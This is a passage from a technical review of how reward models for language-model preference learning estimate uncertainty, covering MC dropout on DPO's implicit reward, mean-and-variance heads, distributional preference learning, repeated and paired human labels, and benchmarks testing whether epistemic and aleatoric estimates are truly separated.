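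"Concrete Dropout" tested learned dropout rates on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the data grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty also fell, and the estimated noise approached its true value.

The epistemic standard deviation falls with more data, as it should, but not by much. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, reports a version of the same experiment in which it stayed between about 0.6 and 1.1, so a thousand times more data cut it by less than half. If the relationship were known to be a straight line, the same increase in data would cut the typical standard deviation from 0.45 to 0.014. A neural network allows many more functions, so its exact posterior would be wider, but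 it's hard to see why it would remain so wide near ten thousand data points.

In a simpler model, the learned spread shrinks too fast. *Deep Insights* solves linear regression exactly and proves that the best drop probability reaches zero only in the limit of infinite data. For one weight with a best-fitting value of 1, and with unit inputs, noise and prior variance, its equations give

p = 1 / (1 + e^(N²/(2N + 2)))

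With ten examples, the rate has already fallen to 1%, and the dropout variance is 0.009, compared with an exact variance of 0.091. With 100 examples, the dropout variance is practically zero, while the exact variance is still 0.0099.

Learning the dropout rate answers the objection that the spread cannot shrink, but it doesn't make the spread shrink at the right speed. Osband and colleagues note that concrete dropout comes with no guarantee about its error relative to exact Bayesian inference. The training objective can also be a poor guide to the rate. In one regression task in *Deep Insights*, it favoured a rate of 0.5 over no dropout, although the network without dropout gave held-out data a higher likelihood.

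Changing the dropout rate does not fix two faults. A weight of zero still produces no spread, and each layer has a single rate for all inputs, so the rate cannot be high for Icelandic law and low for photosynthesis. Any difference in spread between the two topics has to come from the weights and the units each text activates.

### Dropout on an implicit reward

Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, applied MC dropout to language models that have no separate reward model. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy itself on human comparisons. DPO starts from the KL-penalized objective that reinforcement learning uses. For a given reward r, the policy that maximizes this objective is

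π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Every policy is therefore the best policy for some reward, called its implicit reward. Calculating Z(x) requires summing over all possible responses, but Z(x) is the same for two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels from the margin. The developer can put the remaining log-ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss. With β = 0.1, the value Mehta and colleagues used, suppose training makes one response e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as before and the other e⁵ times less likely. The implicit margin is then 0.1 · (5 + 5) = 1, which gives a predicted probability of 73% that the first response is preferred.

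Mehta and colleagues inserted one dropout layer near the output and kept it active during fine-tuning. They fixed the rate at 5%, so Osband's objection fully applies. The other layers have no dropout, so the method treats their weights as known, contrary to Gal and Ghahramani's first condition. Each mask gives every token a slightly different log-probability, and therefore every response a slightly different implicit reward.

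The version for existing datasets computes upper and lower limits on a response's reward by summing, over its tokens, the mean log-probability plus or minus four standard deviations. Adding standard deviations assumes the tokens' errors are perfectly positively correlated. For 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats each, the total standard deviation is 5 nats, whereas independent errors would give 0.5. Long responses may therefore look more uncertain than they are.

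The main version draws 96 prompts at a time and chooses 32 for labelling. It favours prompts where the best response looks much better under optimistic estimates than under pessimistic ones. Mehta and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4o-mini supplying the labels. It beat random selection, especially late in training, and they report gains of over 13% in some cases. They call the results somewhat noisy because they could run only a few repetitions.

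These gains are weak evidence for dropout as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In the experiments on existing datasets, a simpler rule that chose the prompts whose responses had the most variable log-probabilities did worse than the full method. Mehta and colleagues attribute the advantage to how their rule accounts for the policy's decision. Because one language model supplied all the labels in the main experiments, those experiments barely tested whether dropout estimates exclude disagreement between people.

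Mehta and colleagues also prove that a version of their selection rule finds a near-optimal policy. Their proof covers smooth non-linear functions, although *ActiveDPO* (2025), which presents another method for selecting comparisons, objects that such guarantees assume a linear reward. The proof relies on an exact formula for uncertainty that shrinks with each observation. Dropout has no such property, so the guarantee does not carry over to it.

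Mehta and colleagues checked this more directly with 20,560 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The log-probabilities of wrong answers varied more across masks than those of right answers, and the log-probability of a blank answer varied especially little when the model gave one. They conclude that this variation is at least correlated with the model's knowledge.

Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of probabilities. When a model chooses between two tokens, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the log-probability of a token with probability π by (1 − π) times as much. The same change therefore shifts the log-probability of a 1% token 99 times as much as that of a 99% token. Wrong answers are usually less probable than right ones, so their log-probabilities would vary more across dropout masks even if that variation did not reflect epistemic uncertainty.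 A better check would compare answers of equal probability.

### Cost and ranking

Recent reward-model research uses dropout mainly as one method among several, as in Zhou and Biyik's control tasks. *RewardUQ* reimplemented the DPO version with dropout directly before the output layer and included the dropout rate in its hyperparameter search, which partly addresses the problem of a fixed rate. It also mentions a 2025 method by Zhang et al. that uses MC dropout.

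Dropout's main advantage is that it uses little memory. Mehta and colleagues chose it over an epistemic network (a model with extra layers for representing uncertainty) for this reason, after the two did about equally well in early trials. Prediction takes little extra compute only if the masks come late in the network. Ten samples take ten full passes if every layer has dropout, the same as for an ensemble of ten. When dropout comes only before the output layer, one pass computes the embeddings and each mask repeats just the last step. In Llama 3 8B that step uses about 0.5 of 8 billion parameters, so each extra mask adds roughly 7% of the compute of a full pass. A linear reward head needs no sampling, because the formula above gives the variance directly. Training the DPO version still takes a lot of compute, so *RewardUQ* tested it only on models of up to 4 billion parameters, whereas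 methods with a frozen language model went up to 32 billion.

The spread measures how much a prediction depends on individual units. It can still rank inputs usefully within one trained model, where the fixed factor of 0.11 does not change the order. The ranking is most plausible when familiar text activates many units that support the same answer, and the margin on unfamiliar text depends on only a few. It is least plausible when the unfamiliar text differs along directions with small weights, or when large contributions cancel on a question that people have already settled as a tie. A developer can test the ranking by labelling more comparisons of one kind, retraining, and checking whether the spread for that kind falls relative to the rest. Even if it does, the size of the spread is a poor guide to when to stop collecting labels.

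## Estimating the irreducible part: predicted reward variance and repeated labels

Ensembles, Laplace approximations and dropout estimate how much plausible reward models differ, and treat aleatoric uncertainty as what is left over. Other methods estimate the spread of human answers directly, either by training the network to predict a variance along with each reward or by collecting several labels for the same comparison.

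### A spread for every reward

So far, all the noise in the Bradley–Terry formula has been in the label, but the formula also follows from noisy rewards. Suppose a person's liking for a response at a given moment (its utility) is the reward plus independent standard Gumbel noise, and the person picks the response with the higher utility. The difference between two such noise terms has a logistic distribution, so the probability of picking the first response is σ(r − r′). Because every response has the same amount of noise, a network can represent disagreement about a comparison only by shrinking the margin between the two rewards.

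Louis Thurstone's model of 1927 uses normal distributions, which makes it easy to give each response its own spread. If the utilities of two responses have means μ and μ′ and standard deviations s and s′, the chance that a person prefers the first is

p = Φ((μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A mean-and-variance reward model has two outputs, μ and s, and trains on the loss −log p for the response that the person chose.

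Comparisons contain some information about the spreads. Suppose that response C beats B 84% of the time, A beats B 83% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. If all responses were equally noisy, A would beat C only about half the time, since A and C beat B about equally often. A large spread for A explains the figures, which fit a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 for A, a mean of 0 for B, a mean of 1 for C, and a standard deviation of 0.7 for both B and C.

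### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses such models to detect "hidden context", its term for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the model's input. This could include the annotator's identity, their mood or the instructions they were following.

"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" shows that ordinary Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking can differ sharply from a ranking by average utility. In the paper's synthetic test, each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Everyone values alternatives below 0.8 at exactly a. Half of people value the rest at 2a and the other half value them at zero, so the average is still a. The Borda count ranks the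 alternative at 1 equal to the one at 0.45, because half of people think the alternative at 1 is worthless. Ordinary training learned a ranking close to the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), which outputs a distribution of utilities for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced utility values. In the synthetic test, both gave a high variance only to the alternatives on which people differed. The researchers state that DPL does not model uncertainty from limited data, and that its distributions need not narrow to a point even with infinite data.

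For a test on real labels they used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Pooling the halves hides which standard applied. They measured the effect with

r² = Var[μ] / (Var[μ] + E[s²])

which is the share of the variation in utility that the text of the prompt and response accounts for. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The version with discrete values gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on pooled data is clear in both cases, but the level means little by itself, since 0.53 indicates mixed standards for one model and a single standard for the other.

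The predicted spread also helped avoid harmful answers. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving such answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. The discrete DPL model did so 32% of the time when Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by average utility, and 13% when they ranked them by the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66% either way. Avoiding aleatoric uncertainty helped here because an answer that one standard rates highly and the other rates as dangerous has a wide predicted distribution, and so a low 1st percentile.

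One weakness of DPL is that it draws the utilities of the two responses in a comparison independently, although a single person judges both. Suppose two answers are each worth 2 points to biologists and −2 to schoolchildren, but one contains a spelling mistake that lowers its score by half a point for everyone. Everyone prefers the answer without the mistake, but with a standard deviation of 2 for each answer, DPL predicts that only 57% of people will. To fit this comparison, DPL would have to reduce standard deviations that it needs to fit other comparisons, so the variance it learns depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

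### Variances fitted to ratings

The uncertainty-aware reward model (URM) of Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, also has a variance head, but does not fit it to comparisons. Its training data are the scores in HelpSteer 2, a dataset that rates each response separately on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each attribute, the head outputs the mean and log standard deviation of a normal distribution. The loss for a score R is, up to a constant,

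log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

which is lowest, for a given μ, when s² equals the average squared error. The rating scale fixes the units, so the size of the variance is meaningful.

But the average squared error includes the network's own mistakes. For inputs that the network cannot distinguish, this error equals the variance between raters plus the variance of the true mean scores. Suppose raters always give 4 to a correct multiplication and 0 to a wrong one, but the network cannot distinguish the two. With equal numbers of both, its best prediction is a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, even though the raters agree on every item.

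Lou and colleagues tested the head on multiplication problems, which they chose because language models are weak at them. The head predicted much larger variance on these than on examples from HelpSteer 2, which they take as a sign that it can identify unfamiliar inputs. The result also suggests that the head does not isolate aleatoric uncertainty, because all three multiplications in their appendix have the correct answer and competent raters would have little to disagree about.

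URME, an ensemble of three URMs trained with different seeds, estimates epistemic uncertainty as the largest gap between their rewards. This gap was also larger on the multiplications, so both measures rose on a test where only one should have.

The training loss matters as much as the architecture. Lou and colleagues also trained a version that draws a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizes its squared distance from the label. On average that loss is (μ − R)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0 however much the raters disagree. In training, the predicted standard deviation s fell to around 0.01. This version was still more accurate, scoring 92.9% against 91.7% on the benchmark RewardBench when both started from the same Skywork reward model. So a developer who picks the most accurate model may end up with a variance that contains no information about the raters.

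### A variance learned from comparisons

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, go back to comparisons. Their model, PURM, keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but averages it over a normal distribution for each reward:

p = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ − μ′ and variance s² + s′²

Training can produce a spread in the predicted reward. The logistic curve flattens out at high values, so when the model already favours the chosen response, adding spread lowers the average probability and training reduces the spread, s. When the model favours the wrong response, adding spread raises the average probability and training increases s. Comparisons that the model keeps getting wrong therefore end up with wide distributions.

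The code printed in the paper averages −log σ(z) over random draws of z, whereas the formula takes −log of the average of σ(z). The function −log σ is convex everywhere, so adding spread always increases the code's loss. For an evenly split comparison with a margin of zero, the formula's loss is 0.69 whatever the spread, but the code's loss rises from 0.69 to about 1.07 as the standard deviation of z grows from 0 to 2. If the experiments used this code, training pushed every variance down, as in the second version of URM. Variances would then stay large mainly on text unlike the training data.

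Sun and colleagues do not use the variance directly as their measure of uncertainty. They compute how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of many other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

√(2ss′ / (s² + s′²)) · exp(−(μ − μ′)² / (4(s² + s′²)))

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones.

To simulate aleatoric uncertainty, they reversed a fraction of the training labels. The average overlap rose as the fraction approached one half and fell again beyond it, as it should. But reversing half of the labels also removes any reason for the means to differ, and bringing the means together increases the overlap by itself. Two distributions with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 0.14 when their means are 4 apart and an overlap of 1 when their means are equal. The test would therefore probably have succeeded even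 with a fixed variance.

To simulate epistemic uncertainty, Sun and colleagues applied PURM to mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets that were absent from training. The overlap was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat, so the same number rises both when labels conflict and when text is unfamiliar. It was still useful as a penalty in reinforcement learning, where they report that over-optimization began after about 3,000 steps instead of about 1,500.

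### Why comparisons cannot fix the variance

Even with a perfect loss and unlimited comparisons, a variance head has a problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that if one multiplies every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number c, no preference probability changes:

(cμ − cμ′) / √(c²s² + c²s′²) = (μ − μ′) / √(s² + s′²)

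Means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a 76% probability of preferring the first response, and so do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the probability unchanged, as under Bradley–Terry.

Their proposition uses one value of c for the whole model, but the algebra allows a different value for each prompt, just as it allows a different constant. A standard deviation of 3 on an Icelandic prompt and 1 on a question about photosynthesis therefore need not mean that people disagree more about the Icelandic prompt. When each prompt has few responses, the data also leave more than the scale and the constant undetermined. Two responses have four unknown parameters but provide only one preference probability. Even after setting aside the scale and the constant, a prompt needs at least four responses, all compared with one another,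 to provide as many probabilities as unknowns. HH-RLHF has two per prompt, so the network has to infer the rest by generalizing across prompts.

The exact result does not hold for PURM, because its logistic curve adds a fixed amount of noise, which sets a scale. In practice, the difference is small. A margin of 0.85 with a standard deviation of zero predicts a preference probability of 70%, and a margin of 1.7 with a standard deviation of 2.8 predicts almost the same probability.

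Whether the ambiguity does harm depends on how the developer uses the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation, μ − ks, leaves the ranking of responses to a prompt unchanged, because both terms grow by the factor c. Subtracting a multiple of the variance, μ − ks², can change the ranking, because the variance grows by c². With k = 1, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 scores 1 and beats a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which scores 0.75. After tripling all four numbers, the first response scores −3 and the second still scores 0.75, so their order reverses. In an ensemble of such models, members with different values of c would seem to disagree about rewards even though they predict the same choices.

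Fang and colleagues restore the missing information with two quality thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂. For each response, an extra label records whether its utility exceeds each threshold. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and z₁ = Φ⁻¹(q₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(q₂), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 ("acceptable") and 2 ("excellent"). If 84% of people find a response at least acceptable and 16% find it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean μ and the standard deviation s are both 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4. A single threshold would not be enough to determine both, because many combinations of μ and s give the same q₁.

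Training minimizes the preference loss plus λ times a loss for the threshold labels, which mark each response as below both thresholds, between them, or above both. Fang and colleagues compute the preference loss from the share of annotators who chose each response instead of a single majority label. In simulations, the method recovered both the means and the variances, which models trained on comparisons alone did not. On four datasets in which annotators or language-model judges often disagreed, it predicted preferences better than the alternatives and led to better results in best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

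The real-data results are weaker evidence that the learned variance measures human disagreement. Existing datasets lack threshold labels, so Fang and colleagues derive them from another reward model's score or from a judge's combined ratings. Each response then has a single score that is either above or below a threshold, but the proof requires the share of people who would place the response above it. A network that could predict the score exactly would minimize the threshold loss by shrinking s to zero, so some of the remaining spread reflects how hard the score is to predict.

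The accuracy gains may come simply from the additional information about quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) offers a rough comparison. Its reward model outputs a probability for each of a set of whole-number ratings and can learn from labels of "good", "normal" and "bad". Adding those labels raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on model size.

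### What a 50–50 split can mean

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what a developer could infer about people from knowing exactly how often they choose each response. It describes the answers to a comparison with three numbers. Their definitions use m, one person's average answer over many hypothetical repetitions, where choosing the first response counts as +1 and choosing the second counts as −1.

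- μ is the average of m over people, which is the overall preference (here μ is not a mean reward).
- τ is the variance of m between people, which measures lasting disagreement.
- α is the share of answers that would be "neither" if the form allowed it.

Suppose the form forces a choice and people with no preference pick at random. The share choosing the first response is then (1 + μ)/2. If each label comes from a different anonymous person, even infinitely many labels determine only μ. The other two numbers, α and τ, can take any values with α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ². For a 70–30 split, where μ = 0.4, the lasting disagreement τ could be anything from 0 to 0.84.

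Asking the same person twice helps. Two answers coded as ±1 differ with probability (1 − E[YY′])/2. For two different people, E[YY′] is μ². For two answers from one person, it is the average of m², which is μ² + τ. Subtracting one probability from the other gives

(disagreement between people) − (disagreement of one person with himself) = τ/2

The table applies this to four populations that all produce a 50–50 split.

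| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with himself | "Neither", if allowed | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses a mental coin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| Half always choose the page, half always the paragraph | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Biologists and schoolchildren, each 95% consistent | 50% | 9.5% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

A developer needs both repeated labels and an abstain option to distinguish lasting disagreement between annotators, random answers, and the lack of a preference. Asking each annotator the same question again identifies lasting disagreement, but it can't separate random answers from the lack of a preference. An abstain option can, though without repeated labels, random answers look the same as lasting disagreement.

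This is the earlier variance split with people in place of models, so Var[p] is now the variance between people, which equals τ/4. In the example of the biologists and schoolchildren, the total variance of 0.25 is about 0.20 between people and 0.05 within them. Recording who is answering can remove only the variance between people.

The result also limits what more elaborate reward models can learn from ordinary data. *PRISM* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single normal distribution with a mixture of several. The components are meant to capture conflicting preferences, and their variances are meant to capture uncertainty. The paper trains this model on pairwise comparisons and reports better accuracy and less reward hacking than with single-score reward models. But when the labels are anonymous forced choices, a mixture can at best infer from patterns across comparisons whether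 a split in the labels reflects two camps or general indecision, and this inference relies on assumptions that the labels do not test.

### Asking the same person again

Estimating τ for an individual comparison takes many labels. Saravanan and colleagues show that about 9,000 repeated pairs, 36,000 single labels and 570 labels with an abstain option are enough to diagnose one comparison with a 5% error rate, if τ and α each lie at least 0.13 from the cutoffs that separate the cases. These are worst-case figures. In simulations with only 512 single labels and at most 64 of each other kind, the combined data reliably identified all three simulated cases, while single labels alone did little better than chance.

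Estimating the average τ for a topic takes far fewer labels per comparison than estimating τ for each comparison separately. Because the identity is linear, a developer can average both disagreement rates over a thousand comparisons on the topic, with one repeat each, and estimate the average τ to within a few hundredths. That would show whether disagreement about the length of explanations, for example, is mostly lasting, but not which explanations people disagree about.

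Real annotators break some of the assumptions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeats in two datasets of ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM (unrelated to the reward model of the same name), one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among pairs of near-identical items rated by one person, 20% differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, which asks how harmful a prompt is, 36% of same-annotator pairs with similar meanings differed by that much. Some of those pairs differed in how harmful they were, so not all of the 36% is inconsistency.

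In PluriHarms, less consistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so their noise does not simply cancel out. If people with no clear opinion tend to pick one side when forced to choose, their answers shift μ as well, and the developer mistakes their indecision for a preference.

Memory causes the opposite error. An annotator who recognizes a comparison and repeats the earlier answer looks more consistent than he is, which makes τ too high. Repeated labels also can't detect that people understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and someone who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" will both pass a consistency check. Their disagreement counts towards τ, although clearer instructions might remove it. Most preference datasets don't allow a consistency check at all, because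 the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

### Asking two people

Repeated labels from one person divide aleatoric uncertainty into lasting and momentary parts, while labels from two people on the same comparison separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict both people's labels, giving it one person's label before it predicts the other's.

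If the network already knows what share of people prefer each response, the first answer tells it nothing new. For the photosynthesis comparison it predicts 50% before and after. Now suppose that it cannot tell two kinds of Icelandic comparison apart, and that 90% of people choose the first response in one kind and 10% in the other. It starts at 50%. After seeing one person choose the first response, it should predict that the next will do so with probability 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. The size of this shift measures what the network did not know:

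V = p(1) · (p(1 | 1) − p(1))

Here p(1) is the predicted chance of a 1, and p(1 | 1) is the prediction after seeing another person's label of 1. V is 0 for photosynthesis and 0.5 · 0.32 = 0.16 for the Icelandic comparison, the same as Var[p] for two models that predict 90% and 10%. But the labels determine V, whereas Var[p] depends on whether the models happen to disagree.

Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network's predictions about pairs of labels are calibrated, V equals the average squared gap between its prediction and the true share. So, for example, at least 95% of comparisons with V = 0.0005 have a true share within 10 percentage points of the prediction.

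Pairs of labels can also check a reward model that never trained on them. If p̂ is its prediction, q the true share, and y₁ and y₂ two people's answers, then

E[(y₁ − p̂)(y₂ − p̂)] = (p̂ − q)²

With a single label, the average squared error is (p̂ − q)² + q(1 − q), which mixes the model's error with human variation. With two independent labels for the same comparison, multiplying the prediction's errors against each label gives a product that averages (p̂ − q)². For the earlier ensemble whose members all predicted around 90% when the true share was 30%, this product would average about 0.36, revealing their shared error. Each product is very noisy, so a developer has to average over many comparisons.

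Johnson and colleagues tested the method on small images, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the true shares were known quite precisely. They also made a harder version with additional classes and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's predicted squared error with its actual squared error.

| Method | Predicted error | Actual error | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
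|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| One network with a Laplace variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| The same type of network, predicting pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, but its variance did not change. All the methods used the same two labels per image in the main training stage, so the last row's advantage comes from using the labels as pairs. Accuracy was about the same in all three cases.

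This method measures epistemic uncertainty more directly than the others so far, but its guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the training data. If the developer has no paired labels for Icelandic prompts, the network's prediction about the second answer is as baseless as its prediction about the first. V also includes errors from a network too simple for the task, which more labels would not fix. With a fixed budget, collecting two labels per comparison halves the number of different comparisons. Johnson and colleagues did not test reward models, but adapting the method would take only a small change. The network would output the probabilities that both people choose the first response, that both choose the second, and that they differ.

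The two kinds of repetition can be combined by having two people judge each comparison and one of them judge it again later. Across comparisons that the model cannot distinguish, the covariance between different people's answers is the epistemic part of the variance. The covariance between one person's two answers also includes lasting disagreement between people, so the difference between the two covariances measures that disagreement. The remaining variance is momentary variation in each person's answers. Three labels per comparison are therefore enough, in principle, to estimate the average size of all three parts.

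### More labels, or separate heads

Two labels per comparison determine the mean and variance of the true shares, which is enough for the variance split but not for the entropy split. Suppose that in one group of comparisons, the true share is 90% for half and 10% for the rest. In another group, it is 0% for 32% of the comparisons, 50% for 36% and 100% for 32%. Both groups have a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.16, so pairs of labels cannot distinguish them. But the average entropy, which is the aleatoric part, is 0.47 bits in the first group and 0.36 bits in the second.

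*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to k labels per input. If a model's predictions about sets of k labels are calibrated to within ε, then its estimate of the i-th moment of the true share (the average of its i-th power) is off by at most iε/2, for every i up to k. Each additional label therefore lets the model estimate one more moment. The two groups above also have the same third moment, so telling them apart would take four labels per comparison. Collecting that many labels for a reward model is expensive, which is a reason to prefer variance over entropy when the goal is to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty and not only to rank comparisons.

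*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, a 2026 workshop paper, tries to separate the two kinds of uncertainty through the network's design. One head learns the average preference and another learns how widely preferences vary. The heads have separate gradient paths, so errors in one do not directly train the other. On synthetic data with known answers, this design ranked comparisons by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than a standard ensemble-style baseline, and it estimated aleatoric uncertainty about as well as the baseline did.

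On a subset of HelpSteer3 in which annotators disagreed, the baseline's two uncertainty estimates were tightly correlated and the new model's were not. This is encouraging, but low correlation does not show that either estimate is right. A random number would also be uncorrelated with disagreement, and the true quantities may well be correlated if contested topics also have few labels. The paper proposes sending comparisons with high epistemic uncertainty to more annotators and keeping the disagreement in the others as part of the label. In a preliminary simulation that held back some annotators' answers, the rule's routing decisions were in the predicted direction.

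## Tests of whether the estimates isolate the reducible part

A method can output an epistemic and an aleatoric number for every comparison without separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because both numbers may depend on the same underlying quantity. To check whether the method separates them, a tester has to change one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, or use data where the true share of people who prefer each response is known.

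### What a correct split must do

The epistemic estimate should fall as people label more comparisons of the relevant kind. It should be higher where the model's error is larger, and it should not rise merely because people disagree. The aleatoric estimate should rise with human disagreement and stay level as labels accumulate.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, use two terms for these requirements. An estimate is consistent if it follows its own kind of uncertainty, and orthogonal if it does not follow the other kind as well. They show that consistency alone proves nothing. Suppose a developer computes the total uncertainty and reports it twice, once as "epistemic" and once as "aleatoric". The total rises with ignorance and with disagreement, so both estimates are consistent, although the developer has separated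 nothing.

Held-out accuracy and calibration can't show whether the estimates isolate the reducible part, because both depend only on the averaged prediction. An ensemble of ten models that all predict 70% has the same accuracy and calibration as one in which seven models predict 100% and three predict 0%, but Var[p] is 0 for the first ensemble and 0.21 for the second.

### Correlation between the two estimates

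*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), an early benchmark, relied largely on the correlation between the estimates. It compared 19 methods, including ensembles, dropout and last-layer Laplace approximations, on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The researchers applied the entropy split to the twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions. The rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10.

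Some of the correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is real. ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous images than clear ones, so networks also have more epistemic uncertainty about the ambiguous ones. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate this unavoidable correlation at 0.45 or less, though their figure relies on the models' own epistemic estimates.

They also tested each kind of uncertainty separately. For the aleatoric part, they compared the estimates with the disagreement among several annotators of the same image, and almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. For the epistemic part, they checked whether the estimates were higher for corrupted images than for clean ones. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's embedding lies from those of the training classes, did best on this test and was uncorrelated with annotator disagreement. Pairing it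 with the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction came closest to separating the two kinds of uncertainty, with a correlation of 0.15 between the two scores.

That pair is less impressive than it looks, because the Mahalanobis method was the only one trained on the same corruptions that appeared in the test, and its advantage vanished when the researchers made the corruptions one level stronger. The entropy of a single network's prediction measures total uncertainty. The two scores therefore give a developer a detector of unfamiliar inputs and a measure of total uncertainty, which may be useful, but they do not divide that total into parts.

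de Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as a test at all. They prove that if the true uncertainties are correlated in a dataset, good estimates of them must be correlated too. For example, if a reward model has seen few labels on contested political questions, both uncertainties really are high there, and uncorrelated estimates would be wrong.

Low correlation between the two estimates also doesn't show that they separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Swapping the labels on two perfect estimates makes both wrong but leaves their correlation unchanged. Adding random noise to either estimate makes it less accurate and lowers the correlation.

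### Changing one uncertainty at a time

To test orthogonality, de Jong and colleagues ran two experiments. In one they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which changes epistemic uncertainty and leaves the ambiguity of the data alone. They trained for more passes when there were fewer examples, so that the small-data networks would not underfit. In the other experiment they kept all the data and shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples. In each case they used the loss of accuracy as a stand-in for the uncertainty they had added, and combined four correlations into one error:

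UDE = ¼ · ( |ρ(u_a, U_a) − 1| + |ρ(u_e, U_e) − 1| + |ρ(u_a, U_e)| + |ρ(u_e, U_a)| )

Here u_a and u_e are the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, U_a and U_e are the stand-ins for the true uncertainties, and ρ is the correlation. A perfect split has an error of 0. A developer who reports total uncertainty as both estimates would get an error of 0.5 if the total followed accuracy perfectly in both experiments.

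Averaged over four datasets, the entropy split had an error of 0.43 with ensembles and 0.46 with dropout. Flipout, which learns a normal distribution for each weight in the last layers, had the lowest error, at 0.36. All three are only modest improvements on 0.5.

The alternative to the entropy split did worse, with errors from 0.51 to 0.73. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every class score. The average variance is the aleatoric estimate and the spread of the means is the epistemic estimate, similar to an ensemble of mean-and-variance reward models. With ten such networks on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate correlated at 0.11 with the error caused by scarce data and at 0.996 with the error caused by noisy labels. A correct estimate would correlate strongly with the first error and only weakly with the second. For an ensemble of the same size, the entropy split gave correlations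 of 0.96 and 0.31.

In the entropy split, the aleatoric estimates performed worse than the epistemic ones. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose with more data, whereas Wimmer and colleagues had mostly seen it fall. Training length probably explains the difference. On a toy dataset, de Jong and colleagues found that networks trained for a fixed number of passes over the data underfit small samples and overestimated aleatoric uncertainty. Networks trained for longer on the same few examples tend to become overconfident instead. Training length can therefore change the estimate even when the ambiguity of the data stays the same.

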